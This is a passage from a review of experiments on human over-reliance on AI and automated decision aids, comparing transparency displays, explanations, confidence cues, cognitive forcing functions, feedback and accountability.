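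The students may have had little to gain. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an ideal operator with a *d′* of 2 would make about 87% correct decisions with an aid that is right 75% of the time. If the same operator knew which recommendations had a 90% chance of being right and which had 60%, and adjusted perfectly, the figure would rise only to about 89%. Students who adjusted imperfectly could easily have gained nothing.

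Confidence information can be more useful when it identifies advice that is probably wrong. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for handling in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence on each occasion followed less of its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Pilots who rejected all its low-confidence advice would therefore have been right 75% of the time, compared with 40% for students who rejected all "somewhat confident" recommendations.

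In an experiment with collision problems, *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside an aid's recommendations. People followed the aid less on harder problems, where they might have needed it more, because it was less reliable there and they trusted it less.

### Letting people choose what they see

People may ignore information that is always on the screen. If they had to ask for it, they might do so only when they needed it, and then read it properly. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 experiments. Students had one set of missions with low transparency, one with high transparency and one where they could choose.

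Students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it carried no penalty and appeared without delay. In the first experiment, they had rated the missions for which they chose it as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the others. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Having the choice did not make students better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than either fixed display did. In both experiments, students accepted more right recommendations when they had the choice than when transparency was fixed at low, but they rejected no more wrong ones.

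It is hard to tell whether students asked for the information too rarely. They tended to ask for it on difficult missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would confuse the effect of the information with the difficulty of the mission. They may also have misjudged which missions they could manage without it.

The second experiment suggests that people need practice to benefit from a fuller display. Tatasciore and colleagues found no difference in discrimination between students using the low- and high-transparency displays in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, students using the high-transparency display discriminated better. The first experiment had mixed low- and high-transparency missions together, which may have made it harder to develop a consistent way of reading the graphs. The researchers also mention that people who were better at controlling their attention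 gained more from transparency. Those data are unpublished, so readers can't yet assess the result properly, but it fits the idea that extra information helps only people who can pick out the relevant parts.

### Information without a recommendation

If a recommendation discourages people from examining the information behind it, designers could show the information alone. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared designs with and without a recommendation. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the machine's final scores, and a third saw both the scores and the machine's calculations.

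When students received a recommendation, those with extra information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. They were also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and more inclined to agree. When there was no recommendation, students with extra information were right 86% of the time and did no better than the others. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the information works only alongside a recommendation. It does count against the researchers' prediction that information would help more when people had to decide for themselves.

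Recommendations may have made people less attentive. Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. However, recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%, even though only 82.5% of the recommendations were right. In this task, removing them to make people examine the information more closely would have done more harm than good.

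### Why the results differ

Displays that show a machine's reasoning can reduce operators' work or add to it. In the first two nuclear experiments, operators could see what the automation was doing beside the equipment it controlled. In the third, they had to look at separate displays, and they checked the plant less. The amount of information alone does not determine how much work a display creates. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with both the scores and the calculations. The researchers credit the simple symbols in the fullest display for the shorter time compared with scores alone. That display may also have saved students from working out the calculations themselves when they wanted to check a score.

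The vehicle displays also make it easier to confirm right advice than to refute wrong advice. The bars, the green outlines and the labels "better" and "poorer" come from the same calculations as the recommendation, so if the Recommender leaves out rain, they may all favour the wrong vehicle. The operator then has to notice that a symbol is missing and work out whether it matters. When the recommendation is right, the map and the graph usually agree, and the operator can accept it with more confidence. This could explain why transparency raised the hit rate but did not make operators better at rejecting wrong advice, though none of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

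The studies also differ in what they compared. Tatasciore and colleagues' high-transparency display added both the Recommender's scores and its calculations. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) included the scores in both of their displays, so their experiment measured only the effect of adding the calculations. A study can also report a benefit from transparency because people worked faster, felt less burdened or liked the system more, even if they accepted just as much wrong advice. The general trend in favour of transparency is therefore weaker evidence about over-reliance than it first appears.

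Most participants in the vehicle experiments were students with a few hours' experience of the task. Professionals might learn to read such displays better, but they might also come to trust a familiar machine and stop looking at its display. The third nuclear experiment shows that expertise does not guarantee a benefit. Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking people's eye movements, or hiding parts of the display until people uncover them. Either method could show whether operators who accept wrong advice never looked at the relevant part of the display or looked at it and missed the error. Making that part more prominent could help the first group, but the second would need the error itself to be easier to recognise.

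## When do explanations increase over-reliance?

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making an answer easier to check. If a route planner draws its route on a map, the user can quickly see whether it crosses a bridge they know to be closed. But people may also take a clear explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, and so check its answers less often.

### When a check is worth making

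Checking an answer pays off only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals the error. On average, a check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal an error, *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error creates 20 minutes of extra work. A check then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. If it takes three minutes, the person saves time by accepting every answer unchecked. If an explanation shortens the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile. Over 100 answers, the ten errors create 200 minutes of extra work if the person checks nothing. With one-minute checks, the total falls to 140 minutes, made up of 100 for the checks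 and 40 for the two errors they miss.

However, people don't know the true error rate, so they act on the one they expect. If a fluent explanation leads someone to expect only 2% of answers to be wrong, a check seems to save just 0.02 × 0.80 × 20 = 0.32 minutes, so they skip even the one-minute check and lose 200 minutes instead of 140. In this example, a one-minute check seems worthwhile only to someone who expects more than about 6% of answers to be wrong.

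Explanations can also change *q*. They make an error easier to catch when they point to the weak step in an argument, and harder when they draw attention elsewhere. If *q* fell from 80% to 40%, the check would save only 0.8 minutes, and a person who knew the true error rate would be right to skip it.

By this reasoning, over-reliance is sometimes sensible. Someone who skips three-minute checks accepts every wrong answer but still saves time overall. This applies only if the same person does the checking and bears the loss from errors. A clerk who has to check for three minutes to spare a customer a loss may check less than the customer would want.

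### Explanations that make errors easy to see

In several earlier studies, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of those studies, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. To check it, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was no easier than judging the whole meal.

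Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes, which let them vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

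The first of their five studies had 340 participants and used mazes 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers as the mazes became harder. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the other two sizes. This broadly fits the calculation, since a highlighted path saves little work in a small maze and a lot in a large one, but the researchers had also expected a benefit in the medium-sized mazes.

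The later studies varied other parts of the calculation. Some participants got the path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas experiment did not reduce over-reliance, perhaps partly because workers often lacked the knowledge to recognise an error. When *q* is low for this reason, a larger bonus does little to make checking worthwhile.

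A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis in the same way by seeing which part of a scan influenced the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to stop trust from affecting the results by not describing the AI in human terms, calling its answers "suggestions" and not telling participants how accurate it was. Their experiments therefore show that making answers easier to check can reduce over-reliance, but not whether this holds when an explanation also makes the machine seem more competent.

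### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

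Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommended answer, and for LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw the supporting words highlighted. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

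This overall result combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less. These differences are less certain than the overall result because everyone saw the same few AI errors (eight in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT), and different errors might have produced a different pattern.

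The LSAT explanations show how an argument can persuade people without helping them check the answer. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, matching the tone and length of the arguments for the right ones, so the quality of the writing didn't show whether the answer was right. Readers had to find the flaw in the logic, which takes much the same skill as answering the question. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 2% in the LSAT task said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 17% in the review tasks.

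Highlighted words can make an AI's answer easier to accept as well as to check. About 30% of the people who mentioned using explanations in the review tasks said the highlights helped them read faster. But if the AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights a cheerful opening sentence, a hurried reader may stop reading before the complaint at the end.

To counter this, Bansal and colleagues tried a display that also highlighted evidence for the other answer whenever the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often then, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. It also did not significantly improve when a researcher chose the highlights by hand, although participants liked these better. On beer reviews, 53% found the hand-picked explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI-generated ones.

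These results fit the idea that people treat explanations as a sign of competence. They don't prove it, because the researchers didn't ask participants how often they expected the AI to be wrong. People may have expected just as many errors but found the particular argument convincing.

An explanation may also misdescribe how the AI reached its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a separate, simpler model that only approximates the AI. Bansal and colleagues' computer-generated highlights were of this kind. A user may find such an explanation sensible even though the AI relied on something else. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts put more effort into testing AI systems' predictions and less into explaining them afterwards. Such tests could give users a better estimate of the error rate, but users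 would still need a way to check individual answers.

### Details that hide an unusual case

Explanations can also distract people from an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model calculated them, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

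The model added the same amount to an apartment's price for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's calculation corrected this price less than people who saw only its prediction. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave the same result. People who saw a simple calculation based on two features were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

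The visible calculation may have made the model seem more competent, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple, transparent model than in a more complex one whose workings they couldn't see. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest instead that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This would lower *q*, the chance of catching an error, without changing the error rate people expect.

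The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing half the participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the calculation made smaller corrections when there was no message, but seeing it made no significant difference when there was one. This supports the distraction account, but the message may also have led people to suspect that the model was wrong. In the third experiment, where people had estimated every price before seeing the model, the calculation did no measurable harm.

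The same information can be more useful to someone who has time to examine the model. The researchers used the model's weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments it would misprice. Their participants had the same information but had to use it while pricing one apartment after another.

### Evidence without a verdict

AI systems based on language models can give users several kinds of support at once, including sources, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of these cause over-reliance. They asked online workers to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web for each sentence, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. The researchers could show some of these steps and hide others. They compared nine versions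 with unassisted work, using a separate group of about 72 people for each.

The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on about 60% of them. The table shows how the main versions affected workers' accuracy on these sentences, compared with working unassisted.

| What workers saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
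|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

When the assistant was right, workers were correct 71% of the time unassisted, 79% with quotations and 86% with quotations, reasoning and a verdict. But the fullest explanations also did the most harm when the assistant was wrong. Quotations save people the work of searching but leave the judgement to them. If the assistant adds reasoning and a verdict, people can skip the judgement too.

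The over-reliance is striking because workers had good reason to be careful. The screen warned them that the assistant could be misleading, and when it showed confidence scores, it labelled those in this range as low. If the loss and the chance of catching an error were the same as in the earlier example, a 40% error rate would justify checking for more than six minutes.

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, to 73.3%. The *p*-value was 0.023, but at least one of nine independent comparisons would reach that level by chance about one time in five. In a later round with more practised workers, quotations gave no significant benefit, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made workers significantly less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues conclude that people need different help as they improve.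 In these experiments, the evidence that a verdict with supporting detail can cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations improve accuracy.

Jain and colleagues also tested a combined system that used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and people's majority vote otherwise. This system was right on 91.3% of all the sentences when people had quotations to help them and 89.3% when they worked unassisted, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But the unassisted people had worked in an earlier round. When practised workers later did the task unassisted, the combined system reached 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the gain attributed to the quotations.

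### Stated confidence and warnings of bias

Language models can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' confidence, estimated from internal probabilities. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

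Steyvers and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people take explanations as a sign of competence, because they measured how accurate people thought the answers were. When they changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the true accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments did not measure whether people then used their time better by checking the doubtful answers.

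In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

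Hedges can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often with the wrong ones. A model that hedged every answer would mainly make people more reluctant to agree. Even accurate signals don't always help, as the confidence labels in the vehicle experiments showed. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above a certain level, often between 80% and 100%. This rule depends on good calibration and doesn't protect against errors the AI makes with high confidence. The AI's original confidence scores for reviews were poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them before the experiment.

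Designers can also use a display to warn people that the AI is biased, so that they are more cautious. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people in the US to decide whether to grant parole in a series of cases. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.305).

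The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall in agreement of about seven percentage points to a rise of about two. The researchers made exactly half the recommendations right, so the acceptance rates for right and wrong ones can be calculated from the average agreement and accuracy. People accepted about 50% of wrong recommendations without the chart and 47% with it. For right recommendations, the rates were about 68% without the chart and 66% with it.

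The chart could not have helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because Daish and colleagues generated its figures at random and paired high and low bias equally with each kind of recommendation. A chart of real bias might be more useful, but it would still describe the AI's general behaviour rather than the reasons for a particular recommendation.

Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap in accuracy between Black and white parole candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. But each person made only eight decisions alone, compared with 16 and 32 in the other conditions, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a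 simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. However, the chance gaps are so large that the improvement in fairness is hard to accept without a study that uses equal numbers.

### Learning from outcomes

People could correct a mistaken impression of an AI's competence if they found out which of its answers were wrong. Someone who expects a 2% error rate when the true rate is 10% would see about five errors in the first 50 answers instead of the expected one. They might also learn what kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. Without outcome feedback, they can judge the AI only by its explanations and their own checks.

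In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, revised August), Berger, Burton and colleagues looked for this effect in a re-analysis of 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They found that most of the studies gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

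The researchers measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference, in standard deviations, between the team's performance and that of the better of its two members. A negative value means the team did worse than its better member alone. The table gives their estimates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
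| Conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people had explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that these teams did better than their better member. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger. The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the data supported models in which feedback mattered 21 times as strongly as models in which it didn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Across all the studies, with or without explanations, the evidence that feedback mattered was tentative.

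Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. But the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other study characteristic, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes a single obvious confounder less likely but can't rule out a combination of differences or an unrecorded one.

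The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on little evidence. It uses 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. In one of the four, Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's to make synergy more likely. Their teams achieved synergy with explanations, but did about as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. In two of the three tasks, explanations also increased over-reliance, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

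Synergy does not directly measure over-reliance, since a team can do worse than a highly accurate AI either because people accept its few errors or because they reject too much of its good advice. Berger and colleagues examined decisions over time in three studies that had published enough data. People learned to agree more with an AI that performed better than they did, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This suggests that feedback can reduce under-reliance. Testing its effect on over-reliance still requires an experiment that varies feedback and separately counts how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

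Feedback on many real decisions comes too late, or for only some cases. A parole board may wait years to learn whether someone it released has reoffended, and it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done. If an AI system wrongly recommends against parole and the board agrees, no later event will reveal the mistake.

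## Which designs reduce over-reliance, and what do they cost?

People often never learn whether a machine's advice was right, so designers have looked for ways to reduce over-reliance that do not depend on outcome feedback. They can change what happens before the advice appears, while a person reads it, or after the decision. These changes could help people tell good advice from bad, but they could also just make people reject more of both.

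### Holding back the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and other routines that interrupt a quick judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also mentions "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Researchers call such routines cognitive forcing functions. When used with a decision aid, these routines usually delay the machine's answer so that people start thinking about the case before seeing that answer.

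The best-known experiment of this kind predates today's language models. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

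In some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. In the three forcing designs, they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who each tried two designs, with 12 scored meals per design. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to replace. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the other figures.

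| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, although people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also seem to have increased under-reliance. Per 100 meals, people using them made about five more correct choices on the 25 where the AI was wrong and about four fewer on the 75 where it was right. They also distinguished better between right and wrong suggestions, as the gap between their acceptance rates for the two grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19. But the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not significantly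 improve. Accepting every suggestion would have given 75% accuracy.

Whether forcing improves overall accuracy depends on how accurate the AI is. If people accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as in the study, but the AI was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 66% to 63%. With an AI that was right about 80% of the time, forcing would make no difference. These figures are rough because people might treat a more accurate AI differently, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the five-point fall on right suggestions could be due to chance. Forcing may still be worthwhile with a very accurate AI if following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

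The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from committing to an answer, having time to think or choosing when to look. Participants rated the task about equally difficult with and without forcing (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5). These ratings don't support Vasconcelos and colleagues' suggestion that forcing works by making the task harder, and the explanation therefore more worth studying.

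Each design could also cause under-reliance. People who answer first may become attached to their answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that people often keep a wrong answer even when the AI correctly contradicts it. People who have to request advice may not request it when they need it, just as some operators in the vehicle experiments never chose the fuller display.

The evidence in this experiment is mixed on whether forcing functions annoy users, as they are reputed to. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but were not significantly less willing to use them often. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, though this may only mean that they followed more of its suggestions, whichever design they used. The time that forcing functions add is easier to establish. Sessions averaged 15 minutes for 26 meals,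 or about 35 seconds a meal including the questionnaires, so a 30-second wait is relatively long. At 30 seconds a case, someone who handled 100 cases a day would spend 50 minutes waiting.

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. This is a forcing design, even when researchers use it only to measure reliance, so such studies may understate over-reliance on products that show the advice straight away.

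### Preparing people for the machine's errors

People can also be trained before they use the machine for real work. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate complacency. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a run of wrong suggestions did not change how workers treated later ones. Those workers may never have noticed the errors, whereas a trainer can make sure that people recognise a failure.

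Seeing failures can also make people too wary, as research on algorithm aversion suggests. A trainee who learns only that the machine sometimes fails has reason to doubt all its advice, so learning where it fails should be more useful. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report that such information helped people control a changing process with an AI aid. Better performance in that task does not by itself show how often people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice.

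A specific warning could help without making people reject more good advice, because they could check only the cases it covers. In the earlier example, checking all 100 answers for three minutes each would take 300 minutes and save only 160, by catching eight of the ten errors. But if all ten errors fell among 20 cases that people could recognise, such as scans from an old machine, checking only those 20 would take 60 minutes and still save 160. People could accept the other 80 answers without delay.

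Explaining an AI's weaknesses to operators helps only if developers know about them and operators can recognise the cases they affect, and real weaknesses are rarely that clear-cut. Operators may also stop checking for anything they weren't warned about, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that guidance about which features of a case matter should be most useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. If both make the same mistakes, people who are warned will know when to distrust the AI but won't have a better answer.

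### Leaving the conclusion to the person

A design can also show part of the machine's reasoning and leave the person to finish it. The person gets some help but has no machine conclusion to accept. People may also learn more this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews research on forcing functions, cites evidence that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered recommendations instead of accepting them.

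De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations as a form of cognitive forcing in 2025. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This suggests that partial explanations help least with the problems people find hardest.

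In *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. This fits the maze experiments, where people could find an error by following the whole highlighted path. If the error is in the missing part of a solution, people have to reconstruct that part before they can notice it. Partial explanations may therefore suit problems where a complete explanation would persuade people without helping them check it, but there is little direct evidence for this.

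*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the broader objection that, under cognitive forcing, the explanation still covers only the machine's recommendation, even when that recommendation appears late. A doctor considering three diagnoses gets reasons for the one the machine recommends and has to find the case for the other two without help. The paper instead proposes hypothesis-driven support, which would help people examine each hypothesis. But displays that present more than one side, such as those that Bansal, Jain and their colleagues tested, have not clearly improved accuracy so far.

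### Epistemic friction

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose adding "epistemic friction" to decision aids, meaning deliberate obstacles that prompt people to question a recommendation. They discuss tools called reflection machines, which prompt people to think about the decision they are making, and defeaters, which give them reasons to doubt the recommendation.

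Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak kind of automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it, from a strong kind, in which the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Their ethical argument mainly concerns the strong kind. Suppose a decision aid classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that it has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years. Both are warning signs, and the radiologist concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient on the assumption that the system must be right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the radiologist is not acting autonomously, because the action contradicts the radiologist's own judgement.

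They accept that this argument does not cover every case. A radiologist who is unsure, and has good reason to think the system is more accurate, can defer to it without inconsistency. They object only if the radiologist keeps deferring after repeated signs that the system is wrong.

Their other argument is that decision-makers owe it to the people affected to weigh the reasons in each case, which is why organisations keep a person involved in grave decisions. If the radiologist can say only that the system is usually right, nobody has weighed the reasons in that patient's case. The radiologist may still follow the recommendation, but only after judging that the reasons support it.

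Friction could meet the ethical demand for reflection without making decisions more accurate. A radiologist who reflects carefully and then overrules a correct recommendation has exercised judgement, but the patient is worse off. If a system has been more accurate than radiologists on this kind of nodule, its record is relevant to this patient too, although it can't replace checking the warning signs. The ethical argument is a reason to encourage reflection, but a hospital would still need evidence of how many good and bad recommendations people reject as a result.

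That evidence is thin. Jovchevski and colleagues predict, rather than show experimentally, that friction will reduce both kinds of automation bias. The closest support comes from forcing functions and from a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, in which people judged better when an assessment appeared as a question than when they got a causal explanation or no feedback. The two-sided displays mentioned above resemble defeaters, and their results are not encouraging.

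### Feedback and accountability

After a decision, a system can tell people that they seem to trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment with a version of the vehicle task in which one group received this feedback. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make people's use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. Transparency itself improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload.

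The message may have been too general to help. Advice to look carefully is of little use to an operator who has overlooked a missing rain symbol, because it doesn't say what is missing. In the apartment experiment, by contrast, a message about the unusual combination of rooms seemed to offset the harm from showing the calculation. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports explaining specific weaknesses over issuing general warnings.

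Accountability affects people before they decide, because they expect to have to justify the decision afterwards. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, published in 2000, in which people who were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than people who were accountable only for a separate manual tracking task or for nothing. Accountability thus seems to direct people's attention to whatever they expect to answer for. It is easy to announce, but the extra checking takes time, and people who focus on one measure may neglect another.

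Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots described earlier, possibly because pilots already feel responsible for their flights. The form of accountability also matters. Many organisations ask staff to justify a decision only when they overrule the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that this makes disagreement burdensome and makes the machine's output the default. Such a rule may reduce careless rejection of good advice, but it gives staff a reason to accept bad advice. Accountability for accuracy, by contrast, applies equally whether staff accept or reject the advice.

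### Who benefits, and for how long

People with a high need for cognition enjoy mental effort, and researchers have worried that forcing functions help mainly them. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by this trait. With forcing, the high group followed 57% of wrong suggestions, compared with 77% without it. The low group followed 37% compared with 50%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing benefited mainly the high group.

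The difference between the groups is less clear than this suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, both significant gains. The low group fell behind only on a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement. It also wasn't more prone to over-reliance, since it followed fewer wrong suggestions from the start and made more mistakes of its own. The researchers had also excluded 49 people who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results provide little evidence about those who made the least effort.

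Forcing designs have not always reduced bias. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence, but cite only one study for it, and 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices.

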